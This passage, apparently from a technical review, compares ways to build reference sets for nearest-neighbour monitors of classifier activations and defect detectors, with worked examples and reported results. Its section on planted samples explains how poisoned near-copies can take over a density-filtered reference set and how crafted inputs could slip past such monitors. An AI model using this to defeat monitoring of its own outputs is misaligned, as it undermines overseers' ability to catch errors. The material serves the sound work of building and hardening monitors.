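Covering the whole training region does not help when valid inputs lie outside it. Bühler and colleagues built a PatchCore bank from several kinds of product and tested it on a kind that was missing from the training data. Over 17 combinations of product and defect type, average AUROC was 71.7% with a WideResNet-50 and 62.5% with a vision transformer. With the WideResNet-50, AUROC was 100% for discoloured wood but 35.4%, worse than chance, for discoloured leather.

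Labeled PatchCore also uses examples of defects from the other products. It stores defective patches in a second bank and classifies each new patch by which bank is closer. With the WideResNet-50, its average AUROC was 47.4%, slightly below chance. Known failures from one product were therefore a poor reference for failures on another, although they could be more useful within a single classifier whose classes stay the same.

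PatchCore also needs coverage more than a monitor like SENA does. It raises an alarm if any of the 784 patches in an image is too far from the bank. If each normal patch had an independent 0.1% chance of being too far, 54% of flawless images would cause a false alarm. Dropping even a small group of normal patches from the bank can therefore cause many false alarms. A classifier's monitor checks one penultimate-layer vector per image, so dropping a group that makes up 0.1% of valid inputs causes false alarms on at most about 0.1% of them.

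The retained percentages don't carry over either. One percent of an average MVTec AD category is about 1,900 patches from very similar photographs, while one percent of the truck vectors in CIFAR-10 is 50, which would have to represent trucks of every type, angle and background.

Defect detection and classifier monitoring differ most in what lies near the edge of the training region. A defect usually moves some patches away from the normal ones, so a bank that covers all the normal patches still leaves the defect outside. A classifier's mistakes, however, often lie among its correct predictions. If a classifier labels a ship as a truck, and the ship's activation vector is close to that of an unusual training truck, a nearest-neighbour monitor that stores that truck will accept the mistake. A monitor that stores only the dense core would be more likely to reject the ship, but it would also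 reject the unusual truck. Covering the whole region can therefore reduce a classifier monitor's false alarms but cause more misses, and none of these defect-detection experiments measures that trade-off.

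## Does a random or distribution-matching subset do as well?

A random subset consists of m of the n training activation vectors, picked with equal probability. Building it requires no distance calculations and no settings apart from m. On average every group keeps its share, whereas a density ranking favours the centre of the training region and k-centre selection favours outlying vectors. In the earlier two-dimensional example with 900 common and 100 rare samples, the densest tenth contained no rare samples. A random tenth would contain ten on average, and the chance of it containing none is below 1 in 30,000.

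Smaller groups can still drop out by bad luck. If a group makes up a share p of the vectors, the probability that m independent draws all miss it is

(1 − p)^m.

The chance of storing no member of a group with a 1% share is 37% with 100 random draws and 0.7% with 500. For a group with a 0.1% share, it is 90% and 61%. A builder would draw without replacement, which lowers these figures slightly. A 95% chance of storing at least one member takes about 3/p draws, where p is the group's share, or 300 draws for a 1% group. The risk also grows with the number of groups. If each of ten classes contains one 1% group and the monitor stores 500 vectors per class, the chance of missing at least one of the ten groups is about 6%.

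### One percent of ImageNet

Sun and colleagues ran the best-known test of random sampling with their nearest-neighbour detector. They stored either all 1.28 million penultimate vectors from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet or a random 1% of them, then tested the detector on four collections of images from categories outside ImageNet. They reduced the neighbour count in proportion, from k = 1,000 for the full set to k = 10 for the sample. The table gives averages over the four collections, with the threshold set so that 95% of normal images pass. They also used a second network trained with a contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together in the activation space.

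| Network training | Share stored | OOD images accepted | AUROC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 54.7% | 84.4% | 10.3 ms |
| Standard | 1% | 54.3% | 84.6% | 7.0 ms |
| Contrastive | 100% | 38.5% | 90.9% | 10.5 ms |
| Contrastive | 1% | 39.2% | 90.6% | 7.0 ms |

The share of accepted OOD images changed by no more than 1.5 points on any single collection. Scoring with the 1% sample took 7.0 ms, the same as confidence scores that store nothing, so the search added no measurable time. Sun and colleagues then tried ten values of k with 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the data, repeating the draws with five random seeds, and the best result was similar at every size. Scaling the vectors to length 1 mattered far more than sample size. Without it, the share of accepted OOD images rose by about 61 points.

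Reducing k along with the set explains much of this stability. The distance to the 1,000th nearest of 1.28 million vectors is the radius of a ball around the input that contains 0.08% of the training data, and the distance to the 10th nearest of 12,800 estimates the same radius. Because the estimate uses only ten vectors, the share of data inside the ball is off by about a third. This has little effect on the radius because the amount of data in a ball grows steeply with its radius. In 15 dimensions, increasing the radius by only about 2% takes in a third more data.

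We can learn little about rare modes from this experiment. ImageNet has roughly 1,000 images per class, so with k = 1,000 even the full set doesn't capture any group smaller than a whole class. The 1,000th neighbour of an image from a group of 50 unusual trucks lies far outside that group, whether or not the group is in the reference set. The threshold also fixes false alarms at 5% of normal images for every set, so the results don't show whether the monitor rejects different normal images with different sets.

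These results are from 2022, and other detectors have since outperformed the nearest-neighbour score in some comparisons. *COMBOOD* cites a standardised comparison, OpenOOD, in which nearest neighbours did best among methods that work on an already trained network, but reports a statistically significant improvement over that score on most datasets. In *RankOOD* (2025), on CIFAR-10 with OOD images that resemble the training classes, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 34.0% of the OOD images, compared with 48.2% for maximum softmax and 49.9% for a Mahalanobis score. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) also tested nearest neighbours but ranks a multi-scale Mahalanobis score first. *MOOD* (2026) includes several nearest-neighbour variants among 17 detectors for networks that predict the properties of materials. The nearest-neighbour score is still a serious baseline, though no longer clearly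 the best. *MOOD* and *Don't Collapse Your Features* both measure distances to the whole training set, so they don't retest the 1% result.

### Confident samples or random ones?

Roth and colleagues found that greedy selection did better than random selection in PatchCore, but that was on patches of industrial images. *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, 2023) offers a closer comparison for a classifier's monitor. Its monitor uses the activations of a 16-value layer in a network trained on CIFAR-10 and keeps a reference set for each class. It scores an input by data depth, a measure of how central a vector is within a set of vectors. It raises an alarm if at most 5% of the predicted class's reference vectors are at least as far from the centre as the new one.

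They built the reference sets in two ways, always from correctly classified training images. One set contained the images with the highest softmax scores, those on which the network was most confident. The other was a random draw, which they repeated ten times. The unknown images were 400 kangaroos, butterflies, trains and rockets. These are the results for Mahalanobis depth, which measures centrality by the Mahalanobis distance to the class average:

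| Vectors stored per class, of 5,000 | Confident set: alarms on ordinary test images | Confident set: alarms on unknown images | Random set: alarms on ordinary test images | Random set: alarms on unknown images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 51% | 92% | 21% | 62% |
| 3,000 | 43% | 88% | 21% | 62% |
| 4,000 | 34% | 79% | 21% | 62% |

The random sets gave the same results at every size but detected fewer unknown images. Malinovskaya and colleagues advise choosing the reference set by its purpose. They recommend confident samples if the operator needs sensitive detection and can tolerate more alarms on ordinary data.

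The confident sets may not be better at telling the two kinds of image apart, though. The two alarm rates differ by 41 points for the random sets and by 41 to 45 points for the confident ones, so much of the extra detection seems to come from rejecting more images of both kinds. The most confident images form a compact set, and the 5% limit applies to that set, so many ordinary test images fall outside it. Loosening the limit for the random sets would also detect more unknown images, and Malinovskaya and colleagues don't compare the two at equal alarm rates.

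Some of the alarms on ordinary test images are useful, because the network misclassified 958 of the 10,000. With 4,000 confident vectors per class, the monitor caught 88% of these errors and raised false alarms on 29% of the correct predictions. Malinovskaya and colleagues don't separate these two kinds of alarm for the random sets. The random sets had an overall alarm rate of 21%, so they raised false alarms on between 13% and 23% of correct predictions, depending on how many errors they caught.

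These numbers matter for SENA because it discards nine tenths of the samples, and its density filter, like a confidence ranking, removes the less typical ones. The random sets behaved alike at all three sizes, so a full set would probably behave like them too. If so, dropping the least confident fifth or so of each class raised alarms on ordinary images from about 21% to 34%.

Confident sets did badly in a second experiment, on a network that sorts questions into four types. As the sets grew from 400 to 600 of the 700 questions per type, the share flagged by the monitor fell from 68% to 35% for ordinary questions and from 58% to 30% for questions of unknown types. At every size, the monitor flagged ordinary questions at least as often as questions of unknown types. The experiment did not include a random set.

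### Measuring how well a subset matches

A random subset matches the full set only on average, and a particular draw can have too many samples from one region and too few from another. Distribution matching tries to do better by searching for a subset R whose overall statistics are close to those of the full set S. The usual measure of closeness is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two vectors are, such as the Gaussian bump exp(−‖x − y‖²/2b²) from SENA's density estimate. Then

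MMD²(S, R) = avg k(s, s′) − 2 avg k(s, r) + avg k(r, r′),

where s and s′ range over S, and r and r′ over R. The MMD is also the largest difference between the averages of any function f over the two sets, with f limited to a class of functions that the kernel defines and to a size of at most 1. It is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution.

The MMD plays much the same role for a monitor that scores an input by its average similarity to the stored vectors as the coverage radius does for a nearest-neighbour score. With a Gaussian kernel, replacing S with R changes any input's average similarity by at most the MMD. The MMD does not bound the change in an input's distance to the nearest vector. Leaving out a whole group with share p adds at most about 1.4p to the MMD, so a subset with an MMD of 0.02 may contain no member of a 1% group.

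Kernel herding, which Chen, Welling and Smola (2012), in *Super-Samples from Kernel Herding*, introduced, builds R one sample at a time. After choosing T samples x_1, ..., x_T, it adds the x with the largest value of

(1/n) Σ_j k(x, s_j) − (1/(T + 1)) Σ_t k(x, x_t).

The first term is the density weight that SENA uses, up to a constant factor. The second is a penalty for being close to samples that are already in the set, so the method is drawn to dense regions but moves on once it has sampled them. With the ten-value class from the SENA example (10, 13, 15, 16, 18, 22, 40, 41, 43 and 70) and a bandwidth of 3, the steps are:

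1. Nothing is in the set yet, so herding picks the densest sample, 15, with an average similarity of 0.37.
2. The penalty lowers the value at 16 from 0.36 to −0.11, while the group around 40 is too far from 15 to be affected. Herding picks 41, with a value of 0.27.
3. Both crowded areas now carry a penalty, and 22 has the highest value, 0.14.
4. The sample at 10 comes next, also with 0.14. The isolated sample at 70 has 0.10.

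The table compares this set with the other ways of choosing four samples:

| Rule | Samples kept | MMD | Coverage radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densest, as in SENA | 13, 15, 16, 18 | 0.57 | 52 |
| Greedy k-centre, starting from 10 | 10, 22, 40, 70 | 0.39 | 6 |
| Random | varies | 0.35 (root mean square) | varies |
| Kernel herding | 10, 15, 22, 41 | 0.22 | 29 |

The densest samples match the class worse than a typical random draw does. A random draw would miss the group around 40 one time in six, whereas herding includes it. Both methods can leave out the sample at 70.

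Chen and colleagues also compare random sampling with herding on a two-dimensional mixture of 20 Gaussians. Twenty random samples missed some of the groups and crowded into others, while 20 herded samples spread out. Herding takes about as much computation as SENA's density estimate and a greedy k-centre selection combined.

### Prototypes, support points and thinning

*Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) presents MMD-critic, one of several other methods with the same goal. MMD-critic helps people understand a dataset by showing them a few of its members. It greedily picks "prototypes" to reduce the MMD, then adds "criticisms", samples that the prototypes represent poorly. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) describes the criticisms as the samples x whose average similarity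 to S exceeds their average similarity to R by the most. For the four herded values, that sample is 70. A builder could look through the criticisms for rare modes missing from the reference set. Kim and colleagues also used the prototypes to classify inputs, giving each input the class of its nearest prototype. This classifier was competitive with their baselines, but the experiment did not test error detection.

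Mak and Joseph's *Support points* (2016) replaces the MMD with the energy distance,

2 avg ‖s − r‖ − avg ‖s − s′‖ − avg ‖r − r′‖.

According to *Unconstrained support points can leave a convex support* (2026), this is proportional to the squared MMD for a suitable kernel. It is attractive for a monitor like SENA because it needs no bandwidth and because SENA's score is itself an average of distances.

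However, support points are the best positions anywhere in the space, so they need not be real samples. The 2026 paper shows that they can even lie outside the convex region that the data occupy. A vector stored there could make a nearest-neighbour monitor accept activations unlike any in training. *Sample selection from a given dataset to validate machine learning models* (2021) avoids this by replacing each support point with the nearest real sample.

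Kernel thinning, from Dwivedi and Mackey (2021), in *Kernel Thinning*, starts with the full set and repeatedly halves it:

1. It pairs up the vectors and sends one of each pair to each half. The choice is random, but the odds favour whichever assignment keeps the halves alike.
2. It splits each half again in the same way. Three rounds turn 5,000 truck vectors into eight candidate sets of 625.
3. It adds a baseline candidate, such as a random draw of the same size, and takes the candidate with the lowest MMD to the full set.
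4. It goes through the chosen set and replaces each member with whichever training vector lowers the MMD most.

The candidates can include a random draw, so the result is never worse than that draw by this measure. The whole procedure takes on the order of n² kernel evaluations, as a KDE does.

All these sets give every stored sample the same influence. With weights, one stored vector can represent many samples and another only a few unusual ones. According to *SPOT* (2021), MMD-critic gives each of its k prototypes a weight of 1/k, while ProtoDash, from *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017), learns nonnegative weights as it selects prototypes.

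In the ten-value class, storing only 15, 41 and 70 with weights of 0.45, 0.36 and 0.19 gives an MMD of 0.25, nearly as low as that of the four herded samples, and reduces the coverage radius from 29 to 7. Weighting requires storing one extra number per vector. It helps only if the monitor averages over the set, because weights don't affect the distance to the nearest stored vector.

### Can 100 samples do the work of 10,000?

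Carrell, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Rank Thinning*, give an exact formula for a random draw of m from n samples. With a Gaussian kernel, the expected squared MMD is

(1/m) · (n − m)/(n − 1) · C,

where C is 1 minus the average similarity between samples. For 100 samples from 10,000, the typical MMD is therefore at most about 0.1. Dwivedi and Mackey prove that thinning n samples to √n gives an error of order 1/√n, up to constants and logarithms, provided that the data stay within a bounded region and the number of dimensions is fixed. For the same 100 samples, that is roughly 0.01. A random draw would need about 10,000 samples to do as well, so in theory the thinned 100 could replace the full set.

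Chen and colleagues claimed the same fast rate for herding, and their experiments on five-dimensional data came close to it. But Dwivedi and Mackey point to later work showing that the proof fails for Gaussian and other infinite-dimensional kernels. For those kernels, the best guarantee known for herding is no better than that of a random draw.

The comparison of 0.1 with 0.01 also hides constants that depend on the number of dimensions d. Dwivedi and Mackey cite a lower bound by Phillips and Tai for common kernels, including the Gaussian. For some datasets, every subset of m samples has an MMD of at least the order of

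min(√d/m, 1/√m).

The second term is the random rate, and it is smaller whenever m is below d. So for 100 samples with 512 values each, no method can guarantee a better rate than random selection on every dataset. Real activations are probably easier, because they vary mainly in a few directions. Carrell and colleagues prove that thinning beats random selection when the matrix of similarities between samples is close to low rank, meaning that a few patterns account for most of it.

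Whether that holds for activations depends on the bandwidth as well as the data. If the bandwidth is so narrow that every vector is similar only to itself, as can happen in 512 dimensions, the squared MMD is 1/m − 1/n for every subset of size m. Herding and thinning then have nothing to optimise, so their choices are as arbitrary as a choice among SENA's tied weights.

A literature search found no test of herding, support points or kernel thinning for choosing an activation monitor's reference set. It mostly found detectors that use k-centre selection, including *OpenPatch* (2023), which reduces a separate bank for each class of 3D objects, and *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), which selects from chunks of data and merges the results so that the full set never has to fit in memory. Dwivedi and Mackey tested thinning on samples from probability distributions with up to 100 dimensions, and Carrell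 and colleagues used it to speed up transformers and training, and for statistical tests. Chen and colleagues suggested using herding in active learning, but *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024) notes little uptake even there. Malinovskaya and colleagues recommend future work on whether splitting data into parts with similar distributions would make monitoring more reliable.

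For a score like SENA's, a random subset may do nearly as well as a distribution-matching one. In the idealised class of 5,000 Gaussian vectors in 512 dimensions, the average distance from a new input to the full set is about 32 and varies by about 0.5 from one input to the next. Replacing the full set with 500 random vectors changes that average by only about 0.04. Distribution matching could reduce this error, but the error is already small compared with the differences the monitor has to detect. Matching could help more at 50 or 100 vectors per class, where a random draw often misses or over-represents a group.

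## How does selection treat mislabelled, poisoned and rare samples?

The comparison of selection rules so far assumed that every training activation vector is a valid example of its class. Real training sets contain labelling errors, and some contain samples that an attacker planted. In the ten-value class above (10, 13, 15, 16, 18, 22, 40, 41, 43 and 70), the isolated sample at 70 could be a ship mislabelled as a truck, an image that an attacker added, or a real truck seen from an unusual angle, and its distance from the other samples would be the same in all three cases.

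A density filter discards an isolated sample and greedy k-centre selection keeps it, whether or not its label is correct. Suppose such a sample is labelled as a truck and has an activation of 70, and the monitor accepts inputs within 5 of the nearest stored activation. If the monitor stores 70, it accepts every input between 65 and 75 that the network classifies as a truck. This is correct if the sample is a real truck, but if it is a mislabelled ship, the monitor misses the network's errors on similar ships. If the monitor does not store 70, it catches those errors but raises false alarms on the unusual trucks.

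Dropping a valid group can cause false alarms on no more than that group's share of the inputs. The harm from keeping a planted sample has no such limit, because the attacker decides how often to send inputs that resemble it.

Mislabelled samples aren't always isolated, either. SENA stores only vectors of images that the network classifies as labelled, so a ship labelled "truck" enters the truck set only if the network predicts "truck". A network that fits nearly all its training labels probably fits most of the wrong ones too. The ship's vector may then lie among those of real trucks, where a density filter would keep it.

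### How much contamination does each rule let in?

Chae, Wang and Qin (2026), in *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, measured this on industrial images. They added defective images to the flawless training images of MVTec AD and VisA until about 5% of the images were defective, then counted the defective patches in the memory bank. The table shows how over-represented these patches were when the bank held 1% of all patches. Its ranges cover two datasets and two feature extractors.

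| Selection rule | Share of defective patches in the bank, divided by their share in the full set |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.99 to 1.02 |
| K-means, storing real samples | 1.05 to 1.44 |
| Greedy k-centre within each image, with the places divided among images | 2.55 to 3.42 |
| Greedy k-centre over all images | 16.4 to 43.6 |

With 1% of patches retained, a ratio of 43.6 means that 43.6% of all defective patches entered the bank. Good coverage requires storing some of them. Chae and colleagues prove that at least 0.6% to 6.3% of the stored defective patches were necessary to reach the greedy method's coverage radius.

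They then tried cleaning the data before selection. They scored each image by how well patches from other images could reproduce its most unusual patches, and passed only the higher-scoring half to the greedy method. This removed almost all defective patches from the bank. Pixel average precision, which measures how well the detector locates defects, rose in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.4 to 4.3 points depending on the dataset and extractor.

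Keeping 80% of the images gave higher precision than keeping 50% in all 12 comparisons, even though the bank then held more defective patches in 11 of them. On six categories with no defective training images, keeping only half the images lowered precision by 0.9 points. A strict filter evidently discards useful normal variation along with the defects.

### Rules that use the labels of neighbours

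The class labels in a classifier's training set help distinguish a mislabelled sample from one that is merely isolated. Dennis Wilson's 1972 editing rule removes every sample if most of its nearest neighbours, usually three, have a different label. Suppose four ships lie at 66, 68, 71 and 73. The three nearest neighbours of the "truck" at 70 are all ships, so the rule removes it. Without nearby ships, its nearest neighbours would be the trucks at 43, 41 and 40, and the rule would keep it. The rule keeps the group around 40 in both cases.

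Wilson's rule also removes real trucks that lie among ships. Removing them may suit a monitor, since the network is likely to make errors there, but it causes false alarms. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) compares poisoning defences, including a similar rule that rejects a sample if more than 60% of its ten nearest neighbours share a different label.

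Peter Hart's condensed nearest neighbour rule of 1968 has another aim, which is to store few samples while still classifying all the training data correctly:

1. Store one sample.
2. Go through the training set, label each sample by its nearest stored neighbour, and store every sample that gets the wrong label.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass produces no errors.

If we leave out the sample at 70 from the trucks and ships above and start from the truck at 10, the first pass stores the ship at 66. In the second pass, the truck at 40 is closer to the ship at 66 than to the truck at 10, so the rule stores it too. The third pass finds no errors, so these two trucks and one ship are enough to classify all 13 samples correctly.

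The samples Hart's rule keeps make a poor reference set for a monitor. With a threshold of 5, the monitor would reject the trucks at 16, 18 and 22, although 16 and 18 come from the densest part of the class. Hart's rule favours samples near the boundary with another class and leaves out the interior. A classifier can still label interior inputs without those samples, but a monitor with a fixed distance threshold rejects any input too far from a stored sample. Hart's rule also tends to store mislabelled samples, because their neighbours have a different label, so builders who use it should apply Wilson's rule first.

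### What the Trust Score found about filtering

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use a milder density filter than SENA's. For each class, they find the distance from every sample to its tenth nearest neighbour in the class and drop the share α of samples with the largest distances. Here α is a share of samples, not a threshold. The Trust Score of a prediction is then

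(distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class),

with both distances measured to the filtered sets. A low score suggests an error.

The filter is meant to remove stray samples. The score's theoretical guarantee assumes that α is larger than the share of noisy samples, so a builder would choose α based on how noisy the data are. SENA's 90% cut is also meant to save memory, and it is far larger than any plausible noise level.

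Jiang, Kim and colleagues report that the results were not very sensitive to α. On small datasets, they chose it by cross-validation from powers of one half. On MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they skipped the filter to save time, and choosing α by cross-validation did not improve the results. These last experiments used activations from the final layers of image classifiers, so they are closer to SENA's setting than the industrial tests are.

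However, these results are weak evidence against filtering. The score gave little or no improvement over the network's own confidence on these image datasets, and the result on CIFAR-100 was essentially negative, so a better reference set was unlikely to show a benefit. The search also never cut more than half of the samples. The published code includes a filter based on disagreement between neighbours' labels, as in Wilson's rule, but the paper doesn't test it.

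### SoftPatch and the defects that come back

When all the training data supposedly belong to one class, as in defect detection, there are no labels to compare. In *SoftPatch*, a method first presented in 2022, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) give every patch an outlier score, remove the 15% with the highest scores, and run PatchCore's greedy selection on the rest. They also store each remaining patch's outlier score and multiply distances to that patch by the score, but this weighting made little difference with their preferred scoring method.

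That score is the local outlier factor, which divides the density around a sample's neighbours by the density around the sample itself, so a small group can pass if its members are close together. In the ten-value class, using two neighbours gives the sample at 70 a factor of 10.3, while the group around 40 gets 0.9 to 1.2, much like the larger group. With three neighbours, every member of the group of three has a neighbour outside it, and their factors rise to 1.8, above the 1.5 for the sample at 70. SoftPatch uses six neighbours and compares patches at the same position in different images, so a valid pattern that occurs in only a few images may get a high factor.

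The tests added defective images equal to 10% of the training set of MVTec AD. These are the average image AUROCs:

| Memory bank | Clean training data | Added defects removed from the test set | Added defects also in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, greedy 10% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 68.3% |
| PatchCore, random 1% | 91.1% | – | 89.6% |
| SoftPatch, greedy 10% after filtering | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

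Contamination had little effect when the added defects didn't reappear in the test set. Jiang, Liu and colleagues explain that defects in MVTec AD look very different from one another, so a stored defect is seldom the nearest match for a new one. When the same images appeared in the test set, greedy selection's score fell to 68.3%. The random bank lost only 1.5 points, but it started from a much lower score and was a tenth of the size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random selection.

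Testing on images that are already in the bank is an extreme case. *SoftPatch+* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead added slightly rotated or shifted copies. PatchCore then scored 77.8% and SoftPatch 98.1%. Contamination can also occur naturally. In BTAD, another collection, the training images of one product already contained small scratches, and SoftPatch raised AUROC on that product from 87.1% to 93.4%.

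Recurring defects are probably the better guide for a classifier's monitor, because a network that confuses a certain kind of ship with trucks in training is likely to do so again in operation.

### Telling rare from wrong

Jung, Park and colleagues (2025), in *TailedCore*, tested what happens when the same training set contains both defects and rare products. They pooled the 15 products of MVTec AD without telling the detector which was which. Six products kept all their images and nine had only one each. Defective images made up 10% of the training set and also appeared in the test set. The figures are again image AUROCs:

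| Method | Rare products | Common products | All products |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 86.4% | 70.5% | 80.0% |
| SoftPatch | 60.7% | 97.5% | 75.4% |
| TailedCore | 93.5% | 95.8% | 94.4% |

PatchCore kept patches from both the rare products and the defects. SoftPatch removed the defects but also lost most of the rare products' patches. It reached only 67.7% on the rare products even with four images of each, which is consistent with its use of six neighbours, more than the number of images.

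TailedCore looks at the images on two scales:

1. It filters the patches as SoftPatch does and selects greedily from the rest.
2. It also computes one vector for each whole image and estimates how many images show the same product by counting the neighbours within an angle that adapts to the data.
3. It finds the point where these estimated sizes jump, and treats images below it as rare.
4. It selects greedily from the patches of the rare images, without the outlier filter, and adds them to the bank.

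A scratch changes a few patches but barely moves the vector of the whole image, so a scratched screw stays close to the other screws, while the only image of a rare product is far from the rest. Averaged over MVTec AD and VisA, step 3 missed 0.1% of the rare images and wrongly included 5% of the defective ones. A kernel density estimate on the same whole-image vectors missed 2.1% and wrongly included 27.7%.

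A classifier's monitor usually has only one penultimate-layer vector per image, with no features at a second scale. Its builder would need other evidence, such as the labels of neighbours, another layer, or each image's recorded time and location. TailedCore also assumes that all images of rare products are normal, which an attacker could exploit by planting a few images of something new.

*Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* (Safarov, Park and colleagues, 2026) builds many small random banks and combines each sample's distances to them. Rare defects and valid rare samples are both absent from most of these banks, so both stay far from them, and this step alone can't separate the two.

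### Planted samples

In data poisoning, an attacker adds samples to the training data. A single stored vector makes a nearest-neighbour monitor accept every input within the threshold distance of it, as long as the network predicts the matching class. For the attack to work, the network must learn the planted label and the selection rule must keep the sample. Greedy k-centre selection makes it easy to get the sample kept because it picks isolated samples early.

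A density filter removes a single planted sample but can favour a batch of near-copies. If an attacker adds three copies of the sample at 70, SENA's method with a bandwidth of 3 gives each of the four a density weight of 4.00. The highest weight elsewhere in the class is 3.67, so the planted samples take all four places in the reference set. Neighbour-based rules have the same weakness. *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) notes that relabelling samples by their neighbours fails once planted samples are one another's neighbours, and *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) describes an attack that places them close together to exploit this. Planted samples also needn't be outliers. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), discarding the 5% of training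 samples farthest from the mean removed none of the planted ones.

In an experiment with steel-strip images, a few bad vectors were enough to harm detection, though the experiment used ordinary defects and no attacker. Kalantary and Khoramdel (2026), in *When More References Hurt*, replaced 256 of the 51,200 patch vectors in a clean bank, or 0.5%, with defective ones. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.103 to 0.076. Replacing 20% lowered it only a little further, to 0.059. The detector was already weak, so the size of the drop may be different for better detectors.

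Their defence starts from two images that someone has verified as flawless. It measures how far each patch in eight unverified images is from the patches in those two, and discards the farthest 20%. This removed 78% of the defective patches, but 63% of the discarded patches were normal. The filtered bank beat the unfiltered one in all five comparisons on held-out data, by 0.014 on average. A bank of eight verified images did better still, averaging 0.141 against 0.106 for the filtered bank.

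Published tests of deliberately poisoning an activation monitor's reference set are hard to find. The nearest example is *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), which describes Lily, a tool that looks for software backdoors by comparing a program's system calls with a stored corpus of standard behaviour. Planting entries in the corpus lowered Lily's detection rate, and a hardened mode that removed those entries blocked all the attempts. An attacker who knows a monitor's reference set may also try to craft inputs whose activations resemble it, and choosing the set more carefully offers little protection against that.

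### Checks a builder can make

A reviewer can check the 50 most isolated samples of each CIFAR-10 class by hand in under an hour and a half, at ten seconds for each of the 500 images. They can keep the valid ones, correct wrong labels and delete the rest. They should also check the densest clusters, because planted near-copies would be there.

Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, tested a related kind of review after deployment. They built PatchCore banks from ten flawless images and simulated an expert who judged the detector's errors. When the detector rejected a normal image, they added that image's patches to the bank. AUROC improved significantly in 12 of the 15 MVTec AD categories and got significantly worse in none. Removing stored patches that resembled missed defects had almost no effect. The simulated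 expert was always right, and Abbas and colleagues warn that wrong judgements would harm small banks most.

A minimum quota protects the rare groups that a reviewer has approved. The builder divides each class into groups, by clustering or by records such as camera and weather, and reserves some places in the reference set for each. A random draw of 500 truck vectors may include only one or two members of a 1% group, and a quota of ten removes that risk. But a cluster of planted samples would also get a quota, so a reviewer should look at a few members of each group first. Limiting how many vectors come from each source also helps. In tests by Chae and colleagues, dividing the places among images reduced the over-representation of defects from at least 16 times to about three.

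The builder should also measure false alarms separately for each group. If a group accounts for 1% of correct predictions, the monitor could reject all of them and 4% of the rest, and the overall false-alarm rate would still be only about 5%. The test needs images that are not in the reference set, because a stored vector is at distance zero from itself. Twenty images per group can be enough, because if a group's true rate were 5%, the monitor would reject five or more of them in only about one in 400 such tests.

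## How does the scoring rule change what the set must contain?

The monitors need different reference sets because they turn distances into scores differently. SENA averages the distances from the input's activation vector h to all stored vectors, so a random tenth of a class may work about as well as the whole class. PatchCore uses only the distance to the nearest stored vector, so a bank that lacks one kind of normal patch raises false alarms whenever that kind of patch appears. Sun and colleagues use the distance to the k-th nearest vector.

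Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, study a family that contains all three:

D(h) = ( (1/k) Σ ‖h − s‖^q )^(1/q),

where the sum runs over the k stored vectors nearest to h. With q = 1, D is the average distance to those k vectors. As q grows, the largest of the k distances dominates, and D approaches the distance to the k-th nearest. Setting k = 1 gives the nearest distance, and setting q = 1 with k equal to the size of the whole set gives SENA's score.

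The exponent q seems to matter little. Gu and colleagues tested both the average distance over k neighbours and the k-th distance on more than 20,000 synthetic datasets, with k at 3% of the samples. The average failed to beat chance convincingly on at least one of two measures for 69.6% of the datasets, and the k-th distance for 71.0%. Sun and colleagues also found the two about equal on ImageNet. The number of neighbours has a much larger effect on what the reference set must contain, and SENA is the extreme case because it uses all of them.

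### One vector and one number

Suppose that a monitor averages squared distances. Let μ be the mean of the m stored vectors and V their average squared distance from μ. Writing h − s as (h − μ) + (μ − s) and expanding the square gives

(1/m) Σ ‖h − s‖² = ‖h − μ‖² + V,

because the cross terms average to zero. Guibas, Merigot and Morozov (2011), in *Witnessed k-Distance*, prove this identity for any group of points, as a step towards recovering shapes from noisy samples. The application to monitors here is a separate derivation. A monitor that scores by the average squared distance needs only μ and V, so 513 numbers can replace the 256,000 in SENA's 500 truck vectors, with identical decisions.

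SENA averages the distances without squaring them. Since the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance,

(average distance)² = ‖h − μ‖² + V − (variance of the distances from h).

The one-vector formula is accurate when h is about equally far from all stored vectors, as tends to happen in high dimension. For an idealised class of round Gaussian vectors in 512 dimensions, a typical input's average distance to the class is 31.99, and the formula gives 32.00. In 15 dimensions, the values are 5.41 and 5.48. For any round class, the average distance increases steadily with distance from the centre, so both scores rank inputs in the same order and SENA amounts to a single ball around the class mean.

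The one-vector formula is less accurate for a class with separate groups. The ten-value class from the SENA example (10, 13, 15, 16, 18, 22, 40, 41, 43 and 70) has a mean of 28.8 and a V of 329.4. For an input at 41, the formula gives 21.9, but the actual average distance to the ten values is 18.4.

### Inputs between two groups

Averaging has a drawback that remains even if the monitor stores every sample. Suppose that a monitor stores 100 samples, half at −10 and half at +10, and receives one input at 0, where no training sample lies, and another at +10:

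| Score | Input at 0 | Input at +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 10 | 10 |
| Root of the average squared distance | 10 | 14.1 |
| Nearest | 10 | 0 |
| 10th nearest | 10 | 0 |
| 60th nearest | 10 | 20 |

The average distance is 10 everywhere between −10 and +10, so SENA's score is the same in the empty middle as at the data. With the average squared distance, the middle scores as more normal than the samples. The same happens with the distance to the 60th nearest neighbour, because each group has only 50 members and the 60th neighbour of an input at +10 is in the other group.

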